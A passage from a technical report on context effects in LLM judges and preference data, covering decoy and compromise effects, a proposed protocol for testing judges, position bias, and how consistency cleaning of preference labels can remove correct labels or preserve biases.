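Direct comparison can also draw attention to differences that shouldn't count. Tripathi and colleagues took answers that a judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, without changing the facts. This reversed about 35% of verdicts from direct comparisons but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. When two answers followed all the instructions equally well, four open-weight judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. In direct comparisons, the same judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases.

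The lower reversal rate for separate scores may be partly due to their responding less to all differences, including real ones, but another test by the same researchers suggests this is probably not the whole explanation. The test compared an answer that followed a set of formatting instructions, which a program could check, with one that broke some of them. Pairwise comparison and separate scoring both usually picked the better answer. When the worse answer sounded more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed.

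These findings are compatible because a comparison makes a judge more sensitive to whatever differs between two answers, which helps if they differ in quality and hurts if they differ mainly in style. Most of Yagubyan's pairs were probably closer to the second case. The judges' average scores for the two answers differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10, yet they still usually picked a winner.

A judge may get some of the benefit without seeing several answers at once when judging. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes how to turn training examples for separate scoring into additional pairwise examples. Training on both raised a small judge's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight, by 2.5 points. The trained judge still assesses one item at a time.

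### Unknown weights on two criteria

Even a judge that measures every answer perfectly may not know how much each criterion matters to the user. Suppose three answers have these marks out of 10:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Overall mark if accuracy has weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 2 + 6*w* |
| B | 4.5 | 5 | 5 − 0.5*w* |
| C | 2 | 8 | 8 − 6*w* |

Accuracy gets weight *w* and clarity gets 1 − *w*, where *w* ranges from 0 (only clarity matters) to 1 (only accuracy matters).

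One cautious rule is *minimax regret*. An answer's regret is how far its overall mark falls short of the best mark available at the same weights. The judge finds each answer's largest regret over all possible weights, then picks the answer whose largest regret is smallest. Here the largest regret always occurs when one of the two criteria has all the weight, so the judge needs to check only those two cases.

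| Menu | Answer | Regret if only clarity matters | Regret if only accuracy matters | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 3 | 0 | **3** |
| A and B | B | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A, B and C | A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, B and C | B | 3 | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| A, B and C | C | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The judge picks A from the first menu and B from the second. This is a compromise effect, and it violates both IIA and regularity. Adding C gives the judge no new information about A, B or the user's priorities. But for a user who cares only about clarity, it raises the best available mark from 5 to 8, which doubles A's largest regret.

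By contrast, if the weights are equal, a judge that maximises expected value gives A and C 5 and B 4.75, so B loses in both menus. B cannot win the larger menu under any beliefs about the weights. Its expected mark depends only on the average value of *w*, and B beats A only if that average is below 0.46 but beats C only if it is above 0.55.

A judge can be cautious without showing a context effect, for example by picking the answer with the best worst-case mark. The worst-case marks are 2 for A, 4.5 for B and 2 for C, so this judge would pick B from both menus. The switch from A to B comes from measuring each answer against the best one available.

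A developer might defend that way of measuring if the judge serves users with very different priorities. The aim could be to keep every user from ending up much worse off than they had to be, and adding C changes what a user could have had. Someone who cares only about how good the chosen answer is for the user would reject this aim, because adding C doesn't make A or B better or worse.

Another objection to picking B is that tossing a coin between A and C would give the user an average mark of 5 whatever the weights were. B's mark is 5 only if accuracy doesn't matter at all, and lower otherwise. The coin toss's largest average regret is also smaller, at 3 against 3.5 for B. Choosing B every time is therefore hard to defend if the judge makes many similar decisions for the same user. For a single important decision, a developer might still prefer B, because the coin toss could leave the user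 with an answer 6 points worse than the best one.

Although minimax regret depends on the menu, an attraction decoy can never change a judge's choice between A and B under this rule, because the decoy never raises the best available mark. The same is true of the fair-compromise rule described earlier.

The compromise effect in this example also disappears if the developer can specify the weights precisely enough. If accuracy should get between 30% and 70% of the weight, adding C still makes B the winner, but B loses in both menus if the range is narrowed to between 46% and 54%. The hiring prompts described the two qualifications as equally important, so uncertainty about their weights cannot justify GPT-4's shift towards the middle candidate.

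## How to test whether a context effect is an error

A judge that switches from A to B when D appears may be learning something from D, using D to correct a noisy estimate, or showing a bias towards any option with a similar but worse alternative. The verdicts look the same in all three cases, so to distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter has to control where D comes from and measure the judge's beliefs as well as its choices.

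### Dynamic coherence

*Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) proposes a test for choosers who can learn from the menu. The test allows preferences to change with context, but requires the change to match the change in beliefs. Preferences are *dynamically coherent* if the context affects them exactly as the beliefs it produces would on their own. The diner who switches to steak passes, because a customer who knew only that the restaurant was good would order steak too.

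The test uses two groups. People in the first group see the options in one of several contexts and report their beliefs about a relevant fact. Each person in the second group receives the beliefs of one person in the first as background information, then makes a judgment in a context that is the same for everyone. If the second group's judgments differ in the same way as the first group's, the beliefs are enough to produce the effect.

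Sher and McKenzie ran this test in 2014 with two applicants for a programming job. The job used a made-up language called YT.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade point average | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Programs written in YT | 10 | 70 |

People who saw only one candidate offered A a higher salary than B, but people who saw both offered B more. Psychologists call this a *joint–separate reversal* and usually treat it as an error, on the theory that people give an unfamiliar attribute more weight when they see the options side by side.

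Sher and McKenzie suspected a simpler cause, that participants did not know whether 10 YT programs was a lot. They asked the first group to estimate low, average and high numbers of programs among all the applicants, and the estimates were close to the numbers each person had seen. Someone who saw only B could think 70 programs was ordinary, but someone who also saw A had reason to think 70 was good. The second group then set a salary for a single candidate, using the first group's estimates as background. The salaries showed the same reversal, although nobody in this group had compared two candidates. Different beliefs about the applicant pool were therefore enough to explain the reversal.

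That result shows what effect the beliefs could have, but something else might also have influenced the first group. A 2017 study of a wording effect by Leong and colleagues shows one way to check. People rate a basketball player more highly when they read about "shots made" than about "shots missed". The wording also suggests how the player compares with others. When the researchers blocked that inference, the effect shrank, so the inference caused part of the effect.

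The evidence on attraction and compromise effects is less direct. In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer compared the effect implied by people's beliefs with the choices those people made a week later, but did not tell a second group about the beliefs.

Some invented figures for the router replies illustrate how the two-group test would work with a judge. The relevant belief is about whether the customer is a beginner.

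| Measurement | Without D | With D | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group picks B | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| First group's estimate that the customer is a beginner | 30% | 55% | +25 points |
| Second group picks B after receiving that estimate | 41% | 58% | +17 points |

The belief accounts for 17 of the 20 points. If the second group's share had risen by only two points, most of the effect would need another explanation.

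Even cyclical choices can pass this kind of test. Müller-Trede and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of sound systems described by three invented attributes. Each system beat the next on two of the three, and participants could judge what counted as a good figure only from the pair in front of them. A third of the participants made statistically clear cyclical choices. McKenzie and colleagues argue that such choices can be rational if people draw sensible inferences from each pair and don't remember earlier pairs well.

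Dynamic coherence doesn't guarantee that a judge's beliefs are justified. A judge could pass the test even if it mistakes a spoiled copy for a note from an agent who knows the customer. The test checks only whether preferences follow from beliefs, so an experiment also has to check whether the menu justifies those beliefs.

### What researchers have tried with language models

No published study appears to have run the two-group test on a language model. The closest work compares beliefs with decisions without varying the menu. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability captured everything relevant the model had inferred, also knowing the decision would not improve predictions of the true diagnosis.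 In their clinical tasks, knowing the decision did improve predictions, though only slightly for the strongest models.

This complicates the two-group test. If the second group reproduces only part of a context effect, the rest may come from bias, or from beliefs that affected the model's choices but didn't appear in its reports.

Stated beliefs also vary. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), the probabilities models gave typically differed by about 0.1 when the researchers repeated a question, and by 0.11 to 0.22 when the new prompt also described the costs of mistakes. An experimenter should therefore word the belief question identically in every condition and average many replies.

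*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested the theory that context changes people's choices by changing how much each feature matters to them. Contextual cues affected the choices of all 12 models, but only a quarter of the model-cue combinations showed the predicted change in the features' influence. A model can therefore make the same switch as a person for a different reason, so evidence that a human context effect is dynamically coherent doesn't automatically apply to AI judges.

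### A protocol for AI judges

The following design adapts the test to judges. It starts with problems that have a short, known answer, such as a number. Each problem has two candidate solutions, one right and one wrong, and the right one is A half the time. The experimenter then adds a third solution, D, and truthfully tells the judge where it came from.

| Origin of D | How the experimenter produces it | What it shows if D agrees with B |
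|---|---|---|
| Independent sample | A solver works without seeing A or B | B is more likely to be right |
| Random insertion | A coin toss decides whether D repeats A's answer or B's | Nothing |
| Spoiled copy | D repeats B's answer in worse prose | Nothing |

With short answers, we can tell the truth about D's origin while keeping its text the same. If B's answer is 42, all three procedures can produce 42, and one writer can put every D into the same clumsy sentence. Any difference between the verdicts must then come from the stated origin.

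The judge should see every independent sample, including those that agree with A or with neither candidate. The experimenter can pick out the matches with B afterwards. Showing the judge only the matches would make the term "independent sample" misleading, because D would then agree with B whether B was right or wrong.

The experimenter can also calculate how much the judge's confidence in B should change by measuring how often the solver reaches B's answer when that answer is right and when it is wrong. In the earlier mathematics example, an independent match raised the probability that B was right from 45% to 80%, while a copy left it at 45%. The spoiled copy also rules out the defence based on noise, because a copy's position just below B is not evidence of whether B is better than A.

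A human experiment suggests another way to vary what a decoy reveals. *Cues, Beliefs, and Memory* (Mandl, 2022) reports joint work with Gustav Karreskog in which people made 40 choices among three coloured shapes. Each shape was worth its area minus its price, so one option was always best. One option had a decoy, which was the same shape and easy to recognise as the worse of the two. Participants learned the true values after every choice, so they could find out how often the option with the decoy was the best one.

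In the first experiment, the decoy pointed to the best option 67% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. The groups differed by only two percentage points in how often they chose the option it pointed to, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second experiment varied the decoy's reliability much more widely and compared people on 12 rounds generated in the same way for everyone. Each 10-point increase in reliability made people only 1.3 points more likely to choose that option. This suggests that tests of AI judges should use origins for D that differ greatly in how much they reveal. An experimenter could also put D's track record in the prompt instead of describing its origin.

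#### Showing an option without making it eligible

The next step separates the effect of the information D provides from the effect of being able to choose D. The judge sees each problem in three conditions: with D hidden, with D shown but not eligible to win, and with D shown and eligible. The last two conditions give the same information about the answers, so that information can't explain a difference between them in the judge's preference between A and B. Such a difference is an error unless the task's criterion refers to the eligible options.

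This control builds on the revised version of IIA in the comments on *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, which applies only after the chooser has considered every option. The post's own example shows how it works:

- Bet A pays £10 if 1 + 1 = 2.
- Bet B pays £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1.
- Bet C pays £20 if 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173.

Without C, bet B has just under a 25% chance of winning, so it is worth about £7.50 and A is better. But C reveals a correct factorisation, which anyone can check. The smallest prime factor is 71, so B is certain to pay £30. A sensible chooser should therefore switch to B on seeing C, even if C is not for sale.

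The experimenter should toss a coin to decide whether D is eligible, and tell the judge that the coin decided. Otherwise the judge might infer that someone excluded D because it was wrong. The judge should also rank all the eligible answers. If it names only a winner, D may take votes from B and make A look stronger.

A judge can pass this check and still be biased. The unavailable batteries in Simonson's study changed people's choices, and candidates without a work permit sometimes had a similar effect on GPT-4. An ordinary decoy bias could be equally strong whether or not D can win, so the experiment still needs the different origins.

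#### Asking for beliefs and checking the answers

The experimenter asks the judge how likely each candidate is to be right, using separate calls because asking after the verdict in the same conversation could bias the estimates toward the candidate already chosen. In a second set of calls, the experimenter shows the judge only A and B, along with the reported estimates, and asks for a verdict.

With mathematics problems, this last step nearly gives the judge the answer, since a judge that reads "B is probably right" has little left to decide. The two-group test is more informative when the belief is about a fact the verdict depends on, such as the solver's reliability or whether the customer is a beginner.

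The form of the reply should also stay the same across contexts. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compares ratings of outcomes shown separately with ratings of outcomes listed together, and notes that asking for a list of ratings could itself encourage a model to spread them out.

Finally, the experimenter compares the verdicts with the known answers. The judge should become more accurate if it uses independent samples well. Following random insertions can't improve its accuracy on average, because they support the wrong answer as often as the right one. The table shows how to interpret the main patterns when D agrees with B.

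| Verdict with an independent sample | Verdict with a random insertion or copy | Stated belief in B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves towards B | No change | Rises only for the independent sample | Sound inference |
| Moves towards B | Moves towards B | Rises in every case | Coherent, but the judge trusts worthless evidence |
| Moves towards B | Moves towards B | Hardly changes | Bias in the comparison itself |
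| No change | No change | Hardly changes | Consistent, but the judge ignores useful evidence |

The last pattern would earn full marks in a test of IIA, although the judge makes more mistakes than it needs to.

Real results will probably reflect both bias and a response to evidence. Suppose a matching D raises B's share of verdicts by 30 percentage points when D is an independent sample and by eight when it is a copy. If the two effects add up, about eight of the 30 points are bias and 22 are a response to evidence. The experimenter can then check whether 22 points is too much or too little given the solver's reliability.

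Most comparisons between written answers have no single correct verdict. An experimenter can create one by removing a necessary step from a good answer, or can use texts that people have already ranked. Both methods give a standard for judging A against B, but not for how much a third answer should affect that judgment.

### Presentation orders and repeated calls

An experiment with three answers should use all six possible orders equally often, because a model may choose an answer for its position in the list. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three language models which paint colour was best for a child's room. In one set of plain colours, GPT-4o-mini always picked whichever was listed second of three. If an experimenter always listed the compromise option in the middle, this preference for the second position would look just like a compromise effect.

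The models also tended to favour the first option when all the options were good and later ones when all were poor. Adding a poor D might therefore change the position bias, so an experimenter can't measure the bias on pairs and subtract it from the results for triples.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *OSCAR* that averaging over orders removes the direction of a position bias but makes the judge look less sensitive to quality. When two answers are close in quality, the measured sensitivity is the true sensitivity multiplied by 1 − *b*², where *b* is the probability of picking the first of two equally good answers minus the probability of picking the second. A judge that picks the first of two such answers 90% of the time has a *b* of 0.8, so it appears only 36% as sensitive as it is.

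This could create a false context effect. Suppose a judge with that bias would pick A over B 73% of the time if position didn't matter, but picks A only 60% of the time averaged over both orders. If adding D removed the position bias, A's share of the choices between A and B would rise to 73%, even though the judge's view of their quality had not changed. Liu and colleagues estimate position bias as a separate term in the Bradley–Terry formula. A test of context effects could do the same, with a separate estimate for each menu size.

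Repeated identical calls show how much verdicts vary when nothing has changed, and allow the kind of noise correction that Rajput and colleagues used for Jev. An experimenter needs about 390 calls in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in B's share from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. These calls should cover many problems, since hundreds of calls about one problem only show how the judge handles that problem.

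### Near-ties and clear cases

An average over all pairs can hide which pairs' verdicts change. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain why most inconsistent verdicts involve answers of similar quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if A's score is 0.1 higher than B's, A should win 52% of the time, so two independent verdicts will disagree about half the time. If A's score is three points higher, A should win 95% of the time, and two verdicts will disagree 9% of the time. A reversal is therefore evidence of a fault when the scores are far apart, but is expected when they are close.

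Six small AI judges compared 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often each judge chose the same text in both orders, and how well its final ranking correlated with the teachers'.

| Judge | Same choice, closest quarter of pairs | Same choice, furthest quarter | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
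|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 (14B) | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Ministral 3 (3B) | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

GPT-5.4 nano was more consistent than GPT-5.4 mini on close pairs but produced a worse ranking. Across these results and a second set of 200 student essays, consistency on the furthest pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For the closest pairs, the correlation was 0.25 and not statistically significant. The correlations are based on 12 combinations of judge and text collection, all from education and all using pairwise judging.

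Buchanan and Foster found a similar pattern in models' choices between investment portfolios. Position determined none of the choices when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14% when the portfolios involved a trade-off, and 42% when they were equally valuable.

An experimenter should therefore report context effects separately for close and clear pairs. If D reverses a clear preference without giving any new information, that is strong evidence of an error. If it changes only close verdicts, the practical harm may be small, but Brocai and Becker's argument doesn't show this by itself. They treat reversals on close pairs as noise that averages out over many comparisons, but a decoy bias doesn't average out because it always favours the same option. A supplier who added a spoiled copy to every menu could win most of the near-ties.

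The experimenter also has to decide which pairs are close before running the main test, using human rankings or a separate set of calls. Suppose the experimenter calls a preference for A clear whenever A wins all of five trial calls. If A's true win rate is 80%, it will pass this check about a third of the time. When the experimenter then adds D and asks again, A's share will fall from 100% to about 80% even if D has no effect. The experimenter can avoid mistaking this fall for a context effect by comparing fresh calls with and without D.

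## What cleaning preference data for consistency removes

Developers can also use *consistency cleaning*, which deletes, relabels or down-weights preference data that conflict with one another or with a single ranking, without finding out what caused the conflicts. This can produce better models, because many conflicts come from mistakes. But a conflict alone doesn't show whether either verdict was mistaken, or which one, and a bias that affects every label in the same way causes no conflict.

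### Dropping verdicts that break a ranking

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, cleaned one AI judge's verdicts before using them to train another. The first judge compares every pair of answers to a question twice, once in each order. The cleaning then has four steps:

1. Draw a graph with a point for each answer and an arrow from the loser of each pair to the winner. If the verdict changes with the order of the answers, draw arrows in both directions.
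2. Find every group in which the arrows lead from any answer to any other. Three answers in a cycle form such a group.
3. Rank the answers in each group by how many arrows point to them. Answers with the same number tie.
4. Keep the verdicts that match the resulting ranking and drop the rest.

Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Reversing D's win over A would be enough to give the ranking A, B, C, D. But A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each, so the method treats A and B as tied, and C and D as tied. The judge had to pick a winner every time, so its verdicts on the tied pairs can't match the ranking. The method drops those two pairs and D's win over A, which is three of the six pairs. In a cycle of three answers, each wins once, so all three are tied and the method drops all three pairs.

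In the experiment, the large model Qwen2.5-Max judged answers by 14 language models to questions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. Cleaning removed about a fifth of its verdicts. The researchers then trained a much smaller model on the verdicts and tested it on answers by seven other models. They also measured how often each judge agreed with people on a separate set of answers.

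| Judge | Answers in an inconsistent group | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 68% | 68.9% |
| Small model, trained on all verdicts | 60% | 66.5% |
| Small model, random fifth removed | 60% | – |
| Small model, conflicting verdicts removed | 47% | 67.1% |

Removing a random fifth of the verdicts made no difference to consistency, so the method's choice of which verdicts to drop mattered. But the method raised agreement with people by only 0.6 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Max agreed with people most often, although it was the least consistent of the judges in the table.

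The consistency measure also counts some order effects as inconsistency, not just cycles. Suppose A beats B in both orders, but the verdicts on A versus C and C versus B change with the order. C may simply lie between the other two and be hard to distinguish from either. The arrows still connect all three answers, so the measure counts them all as inconsistent. Part of the improvement may therefore be a reduction in order effects.

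An earlier method combines several judges' verdicts before removing cycles. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, found that even GPT-4o's verdicts on ten answers contained a cycle for 64% of programming questions and 38% of mathematics questions. Their method adds up the judges' verdicts, so preferences shared by more judges get more weight. It then looks for the set of preferences with the smallest total weight whose deletion would break every cycle. With equal weights in the example above, that means deleting only D's win over A. Finding the best set can take too long for large graphs, so the researchers used an approximation.

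To test the method, they had the model Qwen2-72B write ten answers to each question in five benchmarks. The table shows the average score of the answers the judges selected.

| Judge | Cycles kept | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| These three combined | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 53.1 | 55.0 |

Removing cycles helped every time, but combining the three small judges helped more. Hu and colleagues also prove that their method recovers the true preferences with high probability if there are enough judges. They assume that each judge gets a true preference wrong less than half the time, and that the judges' errors are independent.

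A decoy that biases all the judges can break both assumptions. If each judge is wrong 30% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 22% of the time and a majority of nine only 10%. But if a decoy makes each judge wrong 60% of the time, adding judges makes the majority wrong more often. A majority of three is then wrong 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73%, even if the judges err independently of one another once the decoy is present.

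### Making labels fit a model

Instead of comparing labels with one another, a developer can compare them with a reward model's scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this to select 26 million preference pairs from a collection of 40 million. They first built a smaller set of about a million pairs with labels from people and language models. They trained their main reward model on the language models' labels, and a "gold" reward model only on labels that people had verified. Two filters then processed the remaining pairs without further human work:

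- One keeps a label if the main reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Otherwise, language models judge the pair again, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples.
- The other keeps a label only if the gold model agrees with it and either the main reward model or the language models agree too. About five million pairs passed.

Both filters make the data more consistent with a single ranking, although neither tests for cycles. Each reward model scores answers one at a time, so labels that all agree with its scores can't form a cycle. Only the pairs that the language models judged again could still form one.

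This project provides the strongest evidence that cleaning can improve a reward model. In an early version, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the initial model, but adding filtered pairs did. Liu and colleagues then returned discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed. This raised the final eight-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

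The gain from reversed labels suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong. It doesn't prove this, because the benchmarks mostly treat one verdict on each comparison as correct, so a model that learned to ignore reasonable minority views would also score well.

The effect of cleaning also depends on what the labels are checked against. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Human checkers raised the score much less when they saw only the conversation and the two answers than when they also had written guidelines, search engines and other tools.

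Another option is to train the people who supply the labels. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move but gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal, then had them compare pairs of short paths. Many learning methods assume that people prefer the path that has earned more points, while others assume that they prefer the path with better decisions, even if those decisions haven't earned points yet.

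When the researchers showed people the relevant number for each path, or taught them to work it out, people's labels fitted the chosen assumption significantly better than an untrained group's. But the better fit did not always help the system that learned from the labels, which learned better rewards from people trained to judge by decisions and comparatively poor ones from people trained to count points. In a second game, people still followed the points rule but not the decisions rule, possibly because learning the harder rule had tired them.

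This approach changes how people label, so developers don't have to delete any labels. For written answers, the equivalent might be to teach labellers to apply fixed criteria whatever the alternatives are, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this. Training labellers has the same weakness as filtering, because the data will fit the developer's assumption even if the assumption is wrong.

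### The case for treating conflicts as noise

If a set of answers has one correct ranking, with ties allowed, every cycle contains at least one mistake. The minimum number of verdicts that would have to change to make a judge consistent therefore can't exceed the number it got wrong. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this minimum to score 13 judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* Each judge compared every pair among six answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts for each of 650 questions.

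On the 599 questions with known correct preferences, the judges that needed more changes also made more errors (rank correlation 0.88). A developer without correct answers to check against can therefore learn something about a judge's accuracy from its consistency.

Most of the inconsistency came from verdicts that conflicted when the same two answers were shown in opposite orders. When one model had written all six answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of the 15 pairs, or an average of 3.75 pairs per question. Each of these pairs needs at least one change, and the average total needed was 4.08, so these conflicts account for at least 92% of the changes. They come from position bias and random variation, neither of which is a good reason to prefer an answer, so this result supports cleaning the data. Like other inconsistent verdicts, these conflicts were much rarer when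 the answers differed clearly in quality.

But the correlation compares judges with one another and doesn't show that deleting a judge's conflicting verdicts will correct its errors. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, deleting them made the trained judge much more consistent but barely more accurate.

### Conflicts that random noise does not explain

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a language model's verdicts come from one ranking plus random noise. Seven models repeatedly compared 50 items in each of four tasks, judging which joke was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit.

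If verdicts reflect a single ranking plus independent noise, then an option A that beats B 70% of the time, where B beats C 60% of the time, should beat C at least 70% of the time. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the researchers found that verdicts fell short of this rule by significantly more than noise alone would produce. Significant violations remained when they held the prompt wording and the order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

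Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with several rankings. For each comparison, it draws ranking *k* with probability π*ₖ*. It then picks at random with probability α*ₖ*, and otherwise applies the Bradley–Terry formula to that ranking's scores, θ*ₖ*:

P(A beats B) = Σ*ₖ* π*ₖ* [α*ₖ*/2 + (1 − α*ₖ*) / (1 + exp(−(θ*ₖ*(A) − θ*ₖ*(B))))]

The researchers tested whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise by predicting verdicts on pairs they had left out. In most cases, the model with several rankings did at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

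Combining several rankings can produce a cycle even when no judgment is mistaken. In the first section's example of a cycle, three replies had marks for accuracy, clarity and brevity. Suppose a judge picks one of these criteria at random on each run. Each run then follows an ordinary ranking, but over many runs A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. If a developer breaks the cycle by deleting the comparisons between C and A, the remaining majorities give the order A, B, C, which is the ranking by accuracy. Deleting either of the other pairs instead leaves the ranking by clarity or brevity, so the developer unintentionally chooses a criterion by choosing which pair to delete.

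A single ranking can hide the different priorities behind people's choices about the runaway car. In the fitted model, 59% of comparisons came from a ranking that protected children and pregnant women, and 26% from one that protected high-status people such as doctors and executives.

Extra rankings can also be repeated errors. In two of its rankings, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver almost level with New York in population. In its most common ranking, it put Denver 41st of the 50 cities, although Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. If a developer kept only the most common ranking, the verdicts would be consistent but still wrong about Denver.

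The results also don't show that every model has several rankings. The newest Gemma model tested had only one on three of the four tasks. Its verdicts on those tasks still broke the rule more than noise would explain, so several rankings can't account for all the violations. The method can't distinguish separate rankings from errors that affect related items together. The study does rule out independent noise around one ranking, the assumption behind Hu and colleagues' proof.

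Feng and colleagues suggest that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. When they had a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, conflicts between the two orders of a pair fell by 16%, and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11%. This method deletes no data, but it left most of the inconsistency in place.

### Models that keep cycles

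A developer who thinks some cycles are real can use a model that represents them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one called the *general preference model*, which gives each answer a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each vector is a point on a circle. The model takes the sine of the angle from one answer to the other and uses the logistic function to convert it into a preference probability. If three answers are 120 degrees apart, each beats the next 70% of the time.

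But no fourth point on the circle can beat all three, because a point beats only those in the half-circle on one side of it. The model therefore can't represent three flawed answers in a cycle and a fourth that is better than all of them. Longer vectors help, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed length is enough for every cycle. Their model adds a Bradley–Terry score to the cyclic part. An answer that scores two points above the others then beats each of them at least 73% of the time, since the sine can't fall below −1. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, this combination was more accurate than either part alone.

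A cycle also creates a problem for training, because a language model has no best answer to learn. One solution from game theory is to mix the answers. A model that gives each of the three replies in the accuracy example a third of the time has an even chance against any one of them.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, extend this idea to judges with several criteria, each of which may have its own cycles. They define a *maximum-entropy Blackwell winner* as the language model with the highest value on this measure:

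Value = the minimum, over all criteria and opponents, of (win rate on that criterion + β × the opponent's distance from a reference model)

The second term limits the comparison mainly to opponents that resemble the reference model, and β sets how strict the limit is. The winner does reasonably well on every criterion, even if another model has a better average. For each prompt, the training algorithm finds the criterion on which the model is weakest. If the model wins 70% of comparisons on accuracy but 45% on clarity, the algorithm trains it to improve on clarity.

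Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way, using checklists written for each prompt. Its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 42.4 to 49.2. A method that combined the checklist marks into one reward reached only 42.5, and a version of the new algorithm with one overall verdict per pair reached 44.2. Judging each checklist item separately also made cycles less common, but did not eliminate them. Even this algorithm discarded some data, because it trained only on the pairs with the largest differences. Zhang and colleagues compare this to filtering out pairs on which the judge was not confident.

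These models can represent a cycle but not context effects because, like the Bradley–Terry formula, they have no term for a third answer when they compare A and B.

### Two decoys

Suppose a labeller ranks reply A above reply B when the options also include a muddled copy of A, but ranks B above A when they include a muddled copy of B instead. If the developer stores only the A–B comparisons and omits the third reply, the data contain both "A beats B" and "B beats A". A cleaning method that enforces one ranking has to drop at least one of them.

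The stored labels are the same whether the decoys misled the labeller or provided useful information. If the third replies came from support agents who knew which customers were beginners and which were experts, each label could be right for the set of replies the labeller saw, and cleaning would delete a correct label.

The same thing can happen with many labels. These invented figures cover 100 menus:

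| Third reply | Menus | A above B | B above A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled copy of A | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Muddled copy of B | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| All menus together | 100 | 48 | 52 |

B wins overall only because muddled copies of B were more common. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 52 wins to 48 corresponds to a lead of just 0.08. If the developer keeps only the labels that match the majority verdict, the 52 labels for B remain, and they are unanimous. No finite lead fits unanimous labels best, because a larger one always makes them more probable. Training will stop at some finite lead, but the data no longer show that the replies were almost equal.

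Cleaning can exaggerate differences in this way even when every conflict comes from random error. In a Bradley–Terry model, the weaker answer's occasional wins are the evidence that the other is only slightly better.

Suppose the developer had collected only menus with a muddled copy of B, and the labeller had put B above A every time. These labels would not conflict, so a method that removes conflicting labels would keep them all, and a reward model trained on them would learn to score B above A. If the developer then used this reward model to filter later labels, it would reject those that favoured A, which are the evidence of the bias.

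Many reward models learn from rankings split into pairs. A single ranking is transitive by construction, so its pairs can't form a cycle, and cleaning can find conflicts only between rankings.

| What affects the labels | What cleaning removes | What a reward model learns from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Many wrong labels, and some right ones that were outnumbered | A more accurate ranking, but with exaggerated gaps between close answers |
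| Conflicting criteria | Labels based on the less common criteria | One criterion, as if nobody had used the others |
| Sound inference from the menu | Correct labels from the less common menus | The common menus' verdict, even where it doesn't apply |
| A decoy bias that always favours the same answer | Nothing, because the labels agree | The full bias |

### The cost of assuming the wrong menu

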